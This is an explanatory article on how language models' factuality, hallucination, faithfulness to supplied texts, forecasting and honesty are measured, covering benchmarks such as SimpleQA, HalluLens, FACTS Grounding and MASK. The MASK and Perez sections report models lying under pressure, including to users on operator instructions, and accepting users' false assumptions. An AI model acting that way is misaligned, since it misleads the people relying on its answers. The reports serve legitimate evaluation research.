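- The question must have a single indisputable answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are right. The writer has to ask "which city" or "which company".
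- The answer must not change. A question about a character's partner in a television series has to name the season. Writers could not simply add "as of 2023".
- Evidence must support the answer. The writer supplied a web page, and a second person answered the question without seeing the first answer. The question stayed only if the two answers agreed and the sources came from at least two different websites.
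- It must have been possible to answer the question by the end of 2023, so that models with later training data have no advantage.
- At least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models must be wrong.

These rules make grading nearly mechanical. A judge model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers read 300 graded replies and disagreed with two of the grades. The best model they tested in 2024, o1-preview, answered 42.7% of the questions correctly.

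The rules do not remove every error. A third person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the judge model marked 56 of those answers wrong. Wei and colleagues examined all 56. The judge was wrong about 15, and the third person had answered incompletely or misread a source in 13 more. The other 28 came from real problems with the questions, which implies an error rate of about 3%. For instance, two reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, and the question about when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at a Canadian exhibition has two right answers, 2014 and 2015. The estimate assumes that the judge never marked a wrong answer correct, and it leaves out any mistake that all three people copied from the same source.

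### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. Much of what was removed was repetition. Some question writers had met the demand for hard questions by reusing a formula, and 119 questions ask when Colombian municipalities were founded. The researchers kept only one question per source page, removed near-duplicates, and balanced the topics and types of answer. They also dropped 809 questions because the source websites restrict AI developers' use of their content.

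They then checked the answer key using both the original sources and models with web search. They removed questions whose sources conflicted, corrected answers where they could, and gave numerical answers an acceptable range. Their record of one model's F1-score at each stage shows how much these decisions affect results. The F1-score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

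| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| After balancing topics and answer types | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| After resolving conflicts over non-numerical answers | 1,117 | 56.1% |
| After resolving conflicts over numbers | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| After adding acceptable ranges | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| After dropping questions that all leading models got right | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The score rose by 4.4 points as the answer key improved, then fell by 2.8 when the researchers deliberately made the test harder. Average scores on the old and new benchmarks are similar only because these changes happen to offset each other.

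The acceptable ranges keep close answers from being marked wrong. The original key listed 8,282 UN Volunteers for 2019, so a model that answered 8,333 was marked wrong. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. But for a question that asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, the range is more than 200,000 wide. A range is a reasonable way to allow for sources that count differently, but one this wide means the model is graded on an easier question than the one it was asked.

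Models that can search the web get nearly everything right on SimpleQA Verified, so Haas and colleagues recommend it only for testing what a model has stored. Google DeepMind (December 2025) reported that accuracy without search rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Models from different developers are harder to compare because some decline to answer far more often than others. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Epoch AI has instructed models to guess since August 2026 and has retired its earlier scores.

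### Facts that change

SimpleQA's rules exclude many of the things people most want to know, such as who holds an office or what the law currently permits. FreshQA and RealTimeQA grade answers to such questions against up-to-date information, so the evaluator has to keep the answer key current. For the cannabis question, an adequate key would need separate entries for Thailand before decriminalization, during it, and after the government reversed course, and the grader would need the date the user had in mind.

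A wrong answer is also harder to interpret, because it may mainly show when the model's training data ends. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model with training data up to September 2023 that names Tokyo when asked about the latest Summer Olympics, although the Paris games have since taken place. The answer is false and will mislead a user who relies on it, but it was correct when the training data ended. Bang and colleagues therefore count it as an error of factuality but not as a hallucination, a term they keep for output that conflicts with the training data or the prompt. An evaluator comparing how well models learn could exclude questions whose answers changed after the earliest training cutoff, but one deciding which product to trust should keep them.

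### Facts on which sources disagree

Haas and colleagues removed questions whose sources pointed to different answers, but Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) created such questions deliberately in *Blind Men and the Elephant*. They took web pages that a standard quality filter would discard, used a language model to find pairs that gave incompatible accounts of the same fact, and turned each conflict into a question. One question asks what birth date was reported for Mother Teresa. Some pages give August 26, 1910, and others give August 27.

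ElephantBench contains 1,094 questions, each kept only if an automated web search found authoritative support for both listed accounts and human reviewers approved the question. The models answer from memory. A reply is complete if it contains every listed account and nothing incorrect, partial if it contains only some of them, and failed if it contains none or adds a wrong one.

Of the 32 models tested, Kimi K3 did best, answering 52.4% of the questions completely. It failed outright on only 2.4%, and nearly all of its other answers gave one account and left out another. Pan and colleagues counted how many pages in their collection supported each account. Models were more likely to give both accounts when the less common one appeared on more pages, and more likely to give only one when the more common one did. We would expect this of systems trained to predict text, but it is only a correlation,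 since the researchers could not see what most of the models had trained on.

ElephantBench can have an answer key for disputed facts because it grades answers against what sources report rather than what is true. Sources give different dates for Mother Teresa's birth, and at most one of them is true. A model that gives only the true date gets the same "partial" grade as a model that gives only the false one. This grading is useful to a historian who wants to hear about the conflict, but it doesn't measure whether a model can tell which source is right.

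### Questions with no answer to give

Some questions have no answer that anyone can look up. TruthfulQA contains a few, including who said "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar", for which the answer key lists "nobody knows" as correct. Llama models answered that people often attribute the line to Sigmund Freud without solid evidence. That is arguably a better answer, but the multiple-choice grading still counted it as wrong.

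A more systematic method is to ask about things that don't exist. In a test called NonExistentRefusal, Bang and colleagues swapped words between the names of real species or medicines, checked the results against databases of real names, and asked models to describe them. They also had language models invent businesses, events and products, and searched the web to confirm that nothing matched. The right response is to say one doesn't know of any such thing. A judge model classified whether each reply treated the thing as real, and its verdicts matched human assessments about 95% of the time.

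The largest Llama 3.1 model accepted 7% of the invented items as real, GPT-4o accepted 42%, and a small Mistral model accepted 86%. One Claude model described an invented plant, *Koponeniella brandegeei*, as a flowering species native to Mexico, and added that this was all it could confidently say.

Evaluators can easily generate new questions, so developers can't train on a fixed list. However, the method only covers questions that are settled, such as whether a plant exists, even when the answer is no. When a question divides experts, the evaluator has to decide whether it is really open before penalizing a model for taking a side, and that judgment can become outdated just as a fact can.

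### When the world answers later

Nobody knows the answer to a forecasting question when the model responds, so the answer can't be in the training data, and the question writer can't record a wrong one in advance. The evaluator waits to see whether the event happens, then grades the forecast against the outcome.

A forecast is usually a probability, and the usual grade is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts:

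Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

Like log loss, the Brier score rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they actually believe. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecast of 1 would score 0.30 on average, and 0.5 would score 0.25. The worst possible Brier score is 1, while log loss is infinite if a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then happens.

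A single outcome is very little evidence of how good a forecast was, since a forecast of 0.8 can be exactly right about the odds and still score 0.64 if the event doesn't happen. Evaluators therefore average scores over many questions. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, collects new questions every day from nine sources. Epoch AI divides them into market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and dataset questions, generated from databases of subjects such as economic statistics, stock prices and armed conflict. Evaluators still rely on a record of the outcome. For example, they grade a forecast of the number of violent incidents in a country against the number listed in the database.

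Forecasters who answer different questions are hard to compare because some events are much easier to predict than others. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains that ForecastBench corrects for this by subtracting an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score and adding back the average difficulty. Since March 2026, ForecastBench's leaderboard has converted the average result to an index, 100 × (1 − √score), on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and a score of 0.25 becomes 50.

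### Are models as good as the best human forecasters?

The human standard on ForecastBench is superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. On the newer index, where higher is better, those scores are about 72 and 68. Models had already overtaken members of the public.

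By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A test of whether Cassi AI's system was exactly as accurate as superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large as the observed one would often arise by chance if the two were equally accurate. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are compatible with parity, but also with a modest human lead that the test was too weak to detect.

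The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the models made theirs later, on other questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute is comparing improving systems with a fixed baseline, and that the statistical adjustment for question difficulty gets less reliable every month. Good Judgment employs superforecasters, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is fair because the comparison depends entirely on that adjustment.

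The market questions also pose a problem, because forecasters receive the current market price with each question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether anyone improved on that price. By August 11, 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A program that repeated the price would therefore have ranked near the top, so parity on these questions is little evidence of an ability to forecast independently. The dataset questions test that ability better, since no market has priced them.

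People have generally beaten models in contests where both answer the same questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews four quarterly tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Professional forecasters finished ahead of the bots in all four, by a statistically significant margin in three, and their lead was larger in the last than in the first. Those bots used models that are now well over a year old, but the professionals are still ahead of every individual bot on the site's current leaderboard. Papers that report victories over superforecasters on past events are hard to trust, according to the same review, because information about the outcome often leaks into what the model can see.

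The best systems are probably close to superforecasters, but the claim that they match them is unproven. The Forecasting Research Institute scheduled a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, which should give a more direct comparison.

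## When is the supplied text the standard instead of the world?

People often ask a model for an output based on a text they supply, such as a summary of a report, a translation of a letter, or an answer about a contract. The standard is then whether the output is faithful to that text, even if the text is wrong.

A translation is judged by its faithfulness to the source text, even when the source is false. If a French sentence names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a faithful translation repeats the error, while one that changes Sydney to Canberra is true but unfaithful. A teacher using the changed translation to check a pupil's French essay for mistakes would never find out about this one. Unfaithful translations can also be hard to notice. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, warn that a grammatical translation may convey a new or irrelevant meaning,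 particularly in languages with little training text.

### Summaries that add to their source

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, measured how often summaries contain things their source doesn't support. They used BBC news articles, each of which opens with a one-sentence introduction by the journalist. Models had to write that sentence from the rest of the article. For 500 articles, three trained annotators read the sentences from four models and the journalist's own, and marked any words that the article didn't support. They sorted these into two types:

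- An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents something in the article. One article named Sadiq Khan as a candidate's likely rival for mayor of London, and a model called Khan the "former London mayor".
- An extrinsic hallucination adds something that a reader couldn't infer from the article. The same article never gave the year of the election, but another model wrote "2016", which was correct.

| Author of the sentence | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | At least one of the two |
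|---|---|---|---|
| The four models | 17–20% | 63–72% | 73–79% |
| The journalists | 7% | 73% | 77% |

The journalists did no better than the models overall because their sentences introduced the articles instead of summarizing them, and so included background that the articles left out. Models trained on these sentences learned to add background too, but they lacked the journalists' knowledge. Annotators looked up the additions and found that over 90% of the extrinsic ones were false, even for the best model.

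Unsupported details in a reference summary also undermine ROUGE, the usual automatic grade, which measures how many words a summary shares with the reference. A model can gain points by adding the same details. ROUGE scores had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.20 with the annotators' judgments of faithfulness. Scores from a program that estimated whether the article implied the summary had a higher correlation, 0.43, but a model can easily score well on that measure by copying the article's first sentence.

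Maynez and colleagues thought that true additions like "2016" should be acceptable if they improve a summary, but acknowledged that researchers had no consensus on this. The standard is stricter in RAGTruth, a later dataset of annotated answers. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* that RAGTruth's annotators could mark a correct statement as hallucinated because the supplied text didn't support it.

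Models have become much better at summarizing news. Bang and colleagues report that by December 2024, GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 1.5% on a leaderboard run by the company Vectara, although some very small models still exceeded 25%. The articles, task and grader all differ from those in the 2020 study, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable.

### What counts as a hallucination?

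Researchers have never used the word "hallucination" consistently. Even within summarization, the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) found them discussing it under terms such as "faithfulness", "factual errors" and "factual consistency". The inconsistency got worse when people began asking models questions without supplying any text, because the answers then had no source to contradict.

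One solution was to count factual errors as well. Huang and colleagues did this in a 2023 survey, which Alansari and Luqman summarize. They divide hallucinations into two groups:

- Factuality hallucinations contradict known facts or invent new ones. Examples are naming Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, or describing somebody's journey to Mars.
- Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions, the supplied text, or the answer's own logic. If a user asks for a translation of a sentence about plastic pollution and the model comments on pollution instead, it has departed from the instructions.

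The division isn't entirely clean. Alansari and Luqman's example of faulty logic is a model that answers 50 when asked for 5 + 5 × 5. The answer is false, but there is no supplied text to check it against.

In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues leave factual errors out of their definition of hallucination. They call inconsistency with the input an intrinsic hallucination, and inconsistency with the training data an extrinsic one. They treat factuality separately because it requires an authority outside the model, and people may disagree about which authority to use. They discuss three answers about the Olympics, including the outdated answer of Tokyo for the latest Summer Games. The last column of the table applies Huang and colleagues' categories to the same answers.

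| Situation | Answer | Bang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks about the latest Games | Tokyo, 2021 | Factual error, not a hallucination | Factuality hallucination |
| The user asks about the latest Games | Cape Town | Extrinsic hallucination | Factuality hallucination |
| A supplied document puts the 2024 Games on Mars, and the user asks where they were according to it | Paris | Intrinsic hallucination, though true | Faithfulness hallucination |

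The two schemes disagree only about Tokyo. Bang and colleagues' best argument for treating it differently from Cape Town is that the two errors need different remedies. A model that answers "Tokyo" has used its training data correctly and needs newer information, whereas one that answers "Cape Town" has invented its answer and could have avoided the error by answering "I don't know".

In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) side with Bang and colleagues for a weaker reason. In their example, the supplied text says Google was founded in 2001, and the model answers 1998, the true year. They argue that separating factuality from faithfulness would make this answer faithful because it is true. But faithfulness depends only on whether the answer agrees with the supplied text, so this answer is unfaithful under either scheme.

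Under the narrower definition, oddly, a claim isn't a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. A large model's training data presumably supports most popular falsehoods, so "Bats are blind" would be a factual error but not a hallucination. Bang and colleagues accept this, which is why they classify TruthfulQA as a test of factuality.

They have also changed what "extrinsic" means. Maynez and colleagues counted "2016" as extrinsic because the article didn't contain it. Under the new definition, it isn't extrinsic if the model learned the date in training. A strict reader would then call it intrinsic, since the input doesn't support it. Anyone comparing rates of "extrinsic hallucination" across papers needs to check which definition each paper uses.

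### Can Wikipedia stand in for the training data?

HalluLens has three new tests for extrinsic hallucination. In PreciseWikiQA, a language model writes a fresh set of 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages for each evaluation. A judge model decides whether the tested model declined to answer and, if it didn't, whether the answer was right. These are some of the results:

| Model | Declined | Wrong when it answered | Correct, out of all questions |
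|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 57% | 27% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 83% | 48% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 14% | 85% | 13% |

The larger Llama model had the lowest hallucination rate of the 13 models tested, partly because it answered fewer than half of the questions. GPT-4o gave more wrong answers but also many more right ones.

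The second test, LongWiki, asks for at least a paragraph, for example about the effects of a cyclone on Réunion. One model splits the answer into separate claims and checks them against passages from Wikipedia. The passages supported 71% of GPT-4o's claims on average and 38% of Mistral Nemo's, the lowest of the 13 models. Very short answers don't score well, because the main score also depends on the number of supported claims, up to 32. The third test, NonExistentRefusal, asks about things that don't exist.

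By Bang and colleagues' definition, the first two tests should compare a model's answers with its training data. Outsiders can't inspect that data for most models, so the researchers use Wikipedia instead, assuming that nearly every advanced model has trained on it. That is probably true, but a model that has seen Wikipedia's answer may also have seen others. If it gives a date that conflicts with Wikipedia but appears on a thousand other pages in its training data, the test counts a hallucination even though the answer isn't one under the definition.

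In practice, PreciseWikiQA is therefore close to a factual quiz with Wikipedia as the answer key. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes FACTS Parametric, which Google researchers built on almost the same basis and call a test of factuality. Its questions all have answers in Wikipedia because developers are widely assumed to train on it. The two benchmarks use the same reference, although they are supposed to measure different things.

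Bang and colleagues preserve part of the distinction. LongWiki checks claims against Wikipedia pages rather than a live web search, because checking against newer information would penalize a model for not knowing facts it could not have learned. NonExistentRefusal also fits the definition better than the other two, since a model is unlikely to have trained on descriptions of something just made up. For the quiz questions, only someone with access to the training data could tell a hallucination from a mistake the model learned from that data.

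### Checking an answer claim by claim

When the standard is a supplied document, the evaluator can read everything the answer is supposed to agree with, and then has to compare the two. A single wrong statement in a long answer can be easy to miss among many correct ones, so graders often split the answer into claims and check each against the document.

HallDetect is a recent system of this type. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, explain how it works:

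1. A language model breaks the answer into short claims, copying the wording so that it doesn't correct a mistake by accident.
2. The program cuts the source into pieces at five scales, from the whole document down to sixteenths, which gives up to 31 pieces. Support for a claim may be spread over several paragraphs or contained in one sentence.
3. A small entailment model compares the claim with each piece. It estimates the probability that the piece implies the claim, that it contradicts the claim, and that it does neither.
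4. The claim's score is the highest probability of implication minus the highest probability of contradiction, even if these come from different pieces.

A score near 1 means that the source clearly supports the claim, and a negative score means that the evidence against it is stronger. A claim that the source doesn't mention scores about zero. To grade the whole answer, HallDetect combines the scores of its n claims:

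hallucination score = 1 − (score₁ × score₂ × … × scoreₙ)^(1/n)

Oukelmoun and colleagues set the hallucination score to 1, the maximum, if any claim scores zero or less, because one false statement can make a document useless to an auditor. They count answers with a hallucination score above 0.5 as unfaithful.

The rule is reasonable for contradictions but unstable for claims that the source doesn't mention. Suppose an answer about the museum leaflet makes ten claims. Nine score 0.96, and the tenth is that the bridge is made of steel, which the leaflet doesn't mention. If the model assigns 4% to implication and 2% to contradiction, the claim scores 0.02, the hallucination score is 0.35, and the answer passes. If the two percentages are swapped, the claim scores −0.02 and the whole answer gets the worst possible grade, so a tiny difference between two small probabilities decides the result.

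### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark uses large judge models instead. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced it, and Cheng and colleagues describe the current version. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. The subjects include finance, medicine and law. A judge model reads the whole answer and passes it only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support.

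A model could pass that check by writing almost nothing. Asked for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, it might reply that the company "faced challenges", which is faithful to the text but too vague to be useful. The judges therefore also decide whether the answer meets the request, and fail it if it doesn't. The final score is the average of the scores from two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.

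Scores on this test can differ greatly from scores on FACTS Parametric, where models answer from memory:

| Model | Answers from a document | Answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored much higher than its predecessor when answering from memory but somewhat lower when working from a document. o3 had a respectable score from memory but the lowest document score of these six models. A factual quiz is evidently a poor way to choose a model for summarizing contracts.

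Those results date from December 2025. In March 2026, the newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported that GPT-5.2 led the document test with 76.17%. The top score was 83.6% when Google DeepMind (2024) launched the first version. The drop doesn't mean models have become worse, because the judges and their instructions have changed, although the prompts are the same.

The judges make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 answers, of which people considered 252 fully grounded and 68 not. These counts follow from the published error rates:

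| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught | Grounded answers wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 |

A judge that passed every answer would have agreed with people 79% of the time, compared with 76% for Gemini and 72% for GPT-5. Such a judge would be useless because it would never catch an ungrounded answer, so Cheng and colleagues sensibly chose judges by a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded answers. But the two judges passed about 70% of the answers on average and people passed 79%, so the leaderboard scores may well be too low. The ranking is more trustworthy, provided the judges are equally strict with every model.

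Human ratings of faithfulness aren't a perfect reference either. *FEQA* (2020) found that people agreed less about whether a summary was faithful when it rephrased its source more heavily.

### When the document contradicts what the model learned

If a document agrees with what a model learned in training, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model relied on the document or its training. Some researchers therefore supply documents that are wrong. FaithEval, a 2024 benchmark that Bang and colleagues recommend, includes passages that contradict common knowledge, are internally inconsistent, or don't contain the answer. Models often gave the commonsense answer even when the passage contradicted it. When the passage had no answer, they frequently supplied one anyway, and newer models weren't reliably better.

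*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) reviews experiments in which models kept a mistaken belief despite being given a correct text, and others in which they accepted a false text because it was fluent.

Perez's own experiment, published in September 2026, adds a user who is wrong. A program collected map and population data for the area within walking distance of a point in Chicago, Paris or Hanoi, and summarized it in a short brief of figures. Sixteen configurations of open-weight models then answered three questions about each place, the last of which assumed something the brief contradicted. Perez repeated every conversation ten times and gave a model one point for using the brief to reject the false assumption, or half a point for a partial correction.

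| Place | False assumption | What the brief gave | Share of possible points, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Supermarkets are within an easy walk | No supermarket among 119 places listed | 65% |
| Paris | The area is calm and low-density | About 26,800 residents per square kilometre | 43% |
| Hanoi | Hardly anyone lives there | About 40,500 residents per square kilometre | 14% |

An inability to read the brief doesn't explain most of these failures. Llama 3.1 stated in its first two answers about Chicago that the brief listed no supermarket, then accepted the user's supermarkets in eight of ten runs. Model size doesn't explain much either. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 4 out of 30 points across the three cities, while Gemma 4, at the same size, scored about 23.

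The Hanoi brief included a general caution that resident counts can be very low in commercial districts. Many models justified their answers by repeating this caution as though it described the district in question.

Perez attributes much of the problem to the reputations of places, such as the Old Quarter of Hanoi, which is known for shops and tourists. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of a model's learned knowledge from its tendency to agree with the user, because both favored the same wrong answer. FaithEval isolates the effect of learned knowledge better because only the passage is false.

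### Did the claim come from the document or from memory?

Perez graded every claim on whether it came from the brief or from outside, and whether it was correct. The four possible labels are a correct reading of the brief, a misreading of it, correct recall from outside it, and a hallucination.

To check the grading, a human annotator and a judge model, Claude Fable 5.1, independently labelled the same 2,203 claims using the same guide. They agreed on 85.0% of them. In 88 of the 330 disagreements, the human labelled a claim as correctly following from the brief, while the judge labelled it as sound recall. One example was the claim that convenience stores offer limited fresh produce. Both graders accepted the claim but disagreed about whether it should be checked against the brief or the outside world.

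Another 44 disagreements concerned answers that accepted the user's false assumption. The human labeled these answers as misreadings of the brief, and the judge labeled them as hallucinations. If the labels record only whether a claim is acceptable, agreement rises to 91.6%, so over two fifths of the disagreements were only about where a claim came from.

Clearer instructions would settle some of these cases, but nearly every inference from a text uses some outside knowledge, and evaluators have to decide how much to allow. The Chicago brief lists four convenience stores and doesn't describe what they sell, so a reader needs to know what convenience stores are usually like to infer "limited fresh produce". Maynez and colleagues faced the same question, since they excluded anything that a reader could infer from the article. If an article mentioned Barack Obama and the office of the president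 without connecting them, a journalist's "President Obama" could count as an intrinsic hallucination.

### Which should win when the user hasn't said?

If a user asks what a document contains or asks for a translation, the text should determine the answer. The hard cases are when a user attaches a document and asks a plain question, such as a museum visitor who attaches a leaflet and asks when a bridge opened.

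Hajji and colleagues hold that the model must follow the text even when the model's own information is correct. This makes practical sense, since people often supply documents precisely because the model's information may be out of date. A model trained before a company appointed a new director can't easily tell a correct new staff list from one with a mistake in it. If it overrules the list whenever the list conflicts with its training data, it will reject many of the updates the list was meant to provide.

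On the other hand, users may act on the answer. Suppose a leaflet misprints a dose of medicine as ten times the usual amount. A faithful summary would repeat this dangerous error, which few users would want. Bang and colleagues let the choice of standard depend on the application. That seems right when the application is known, but a general-purpose assistant often has to answer without knowing it.

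Usually the best reply reports the text and points out the conflict. For example, it might say that the leaflet gives 500 milligrams but the usual dose is 50. This adds one clause and lets the reader decide. The model should include such a warning only when there are strong grounds to doubt the text, or warnings will clutter every answer about recent events.

Many graders would mishandle that reply. A strict faithfulness judge would fail it because the usual dose it mentions isn't in the leaflet. That is fair in FACTS Grounding, whose prompts forbid outside knowledge, but wrong for a product whose users expect to be warned. FaithEval's automatic check is more lenient because it only looks for the expected phrase. It would pass "The document puts the Games on Mars, but they were in Paris", but also "The Games were not on Mars", which contradicts the document.

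Evaluators can avoid much of this by stating in the prompt which source takes priority. Perez told the models to rely on the brief first, to use general knowledge only where the brief was silent, and never to contradict it. A model that then contradicts the brief has failed to follow an instruction, whereas without that instruction it may only have made a different guess about what the user wanted.

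## Should a model be graded against what it knows?

An evaluator who compares answers only with the facts, or only with a supplied text, can't tell a lie from a mistake. If a model has learned the wrong date for a bridge, giving that date is an honest mistake, while giving the right one just to please the user is dishonest. The evaluator therefore needs some record of what the model believes, or at least of how sure it is.

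### Honesty and accuracy

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that someone accept it as true. They use "accuracy" for agreement between the belief and the facts. In 2020 the US poverty rate was 11.4%, which gives four combinations:

| The model believes | It asserts | Belief accurate? | Statement honest? |
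|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Yes | Yes |
| 11.4% | 4% | Yes | No |
| 4% | 4% | No | Yes |
| 4% | 11.4% | No | No, though the statement is true |

Ren and colleagues complain that developers have presented tests of accuracy as tests of honesty. In 2023, for example, Anthropic described its honesty evaluations as testing whether models gave accurate, factual information. A model can improve on such a test by learning more facts, without becoming less willing to deceive.

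### How MASK works

MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. It has about 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public and the rest are held back to detect overfitting. Each example contains a proposition with a gap to fill, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 {was/was not} above 5%". The test then has four steps:

1. **Pressure.** The model receives a prompt in which a false statement would serve some purpose. It might have to write a press statement for a politician who wants poverty to look lower.
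2. **Belief.** The evaluator asks about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, two more questions approach it indirectly.
3. **Extraction.** A judge model reads each response and records how it fills the gap. A vague phrase like "some people say" counts as no clear answer.
4. **Comparison.** A program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief, and the belief with the facts. A mismatch in the first comparison is a lie, and a mismatch in the second is an inaccuracy.

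If a model's answers to neutral prompts conflict, MASK records that the model has no belief and doesn't count its response as a lie. It doesn't count evasive answers as lies either.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), a later study that uses MASK, lists MASK's six kinds of pressure. Five prompt the model to misreport a well-known fact, stand by a falsehood it has already told, invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or write disinformation. In the sixth, the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, contains a fact that the user can't see and encourages the model to tell the user something different. The evaluator then doesn't need to ask what the model believes, because the fact is in the prompt.

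### What MASK found

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. These are some of the lie rates:

| Model | Share of examples on which it lied |
|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 28.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |

No model in the main comparison was explicitly honest on more than 46% of examples. The other examples were lies, evasions, or cases where the model had no consistent belief. A system prompt that asked for honesty raised the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models by 12.2% and 8.8%. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are a poor guide to current models.

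Across 27 models, those trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The lower honesty scores may partly come from the scoring method, because a small model that contradicts itself under neutral questioning has no recorded belief and so can't be scored as lying. Larger models passed the consistency checks more often, so more of their answers could be counted as lies. A model that evaded every question would get a perfect honesty score, just as it would get a perfect truthfulness score on TruthfulQA.

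Two checks support the labels. The researchers graded 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic result on 86.4%. They also asked GPT-4o a follow-up question after its answers, designed to release it from its assigned role, and its admissions of lying matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of the clear cases.

These may not all be lies. Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and did not test for it separately. A model that writes a false press statement on request is arguably closer to an unscrupulous ghostwriter than to someone deceiving the person they are talking to. The public would be misled either way, so the behavior is worth measuring. But a lie rate of 45% under this kind of pressure doesn't mean a model deceives ordinary users 45% of the time.

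### Does a model have beliefs?

MASK can compare a statement with a belief only if the model has beliefs, and it isn't obvious that a text predictor does. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two methods for reading a model's beliefs from its internal activity and found neither reliable. One failed when they merely negated the sentences. They still considered it an open question for experiments whether models have beliefs, because a system might well predict text better by keeping track of what is true.

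Ren and colleagues define belief by a model's behavior rather than by reading its internals. They count an answer as the model's belief if the model gives it when nothing pressures it to lie, and if its answers to related questions agree. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will also name Paris as the destination when someone asks for directions to the French capital. They also cite evidence that models represent the world internally, such as a network trained on Othello moves that keeps track of the board.

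This definition is good enough for MASK, which measures whether pressure changes the answer a model would otherwise give. That matters whether or not we call the original answer a belief. But a neutral question is still a prompt, and a consistent reply may only be what the model writes for an ordinary questioner. Consistency also can't distinguish a belief that bats are blind from a habit of repeating the phrase, except to the extent that the indirect questions require the model to use the claim.

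For many questions, the model has no belief to grade its answer against. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, none of them could serve as the reference, and the honest reply would have been "I don't know". *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats such incompatible answers as a sign that the model has no stable belief.

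### Why error-free text still leads to errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, offer an explanation of why models guess instead. Their paper, published in *Nature*, revises a September 2025 OpenAI preprint. It has one argument about pretraining and another about grading.

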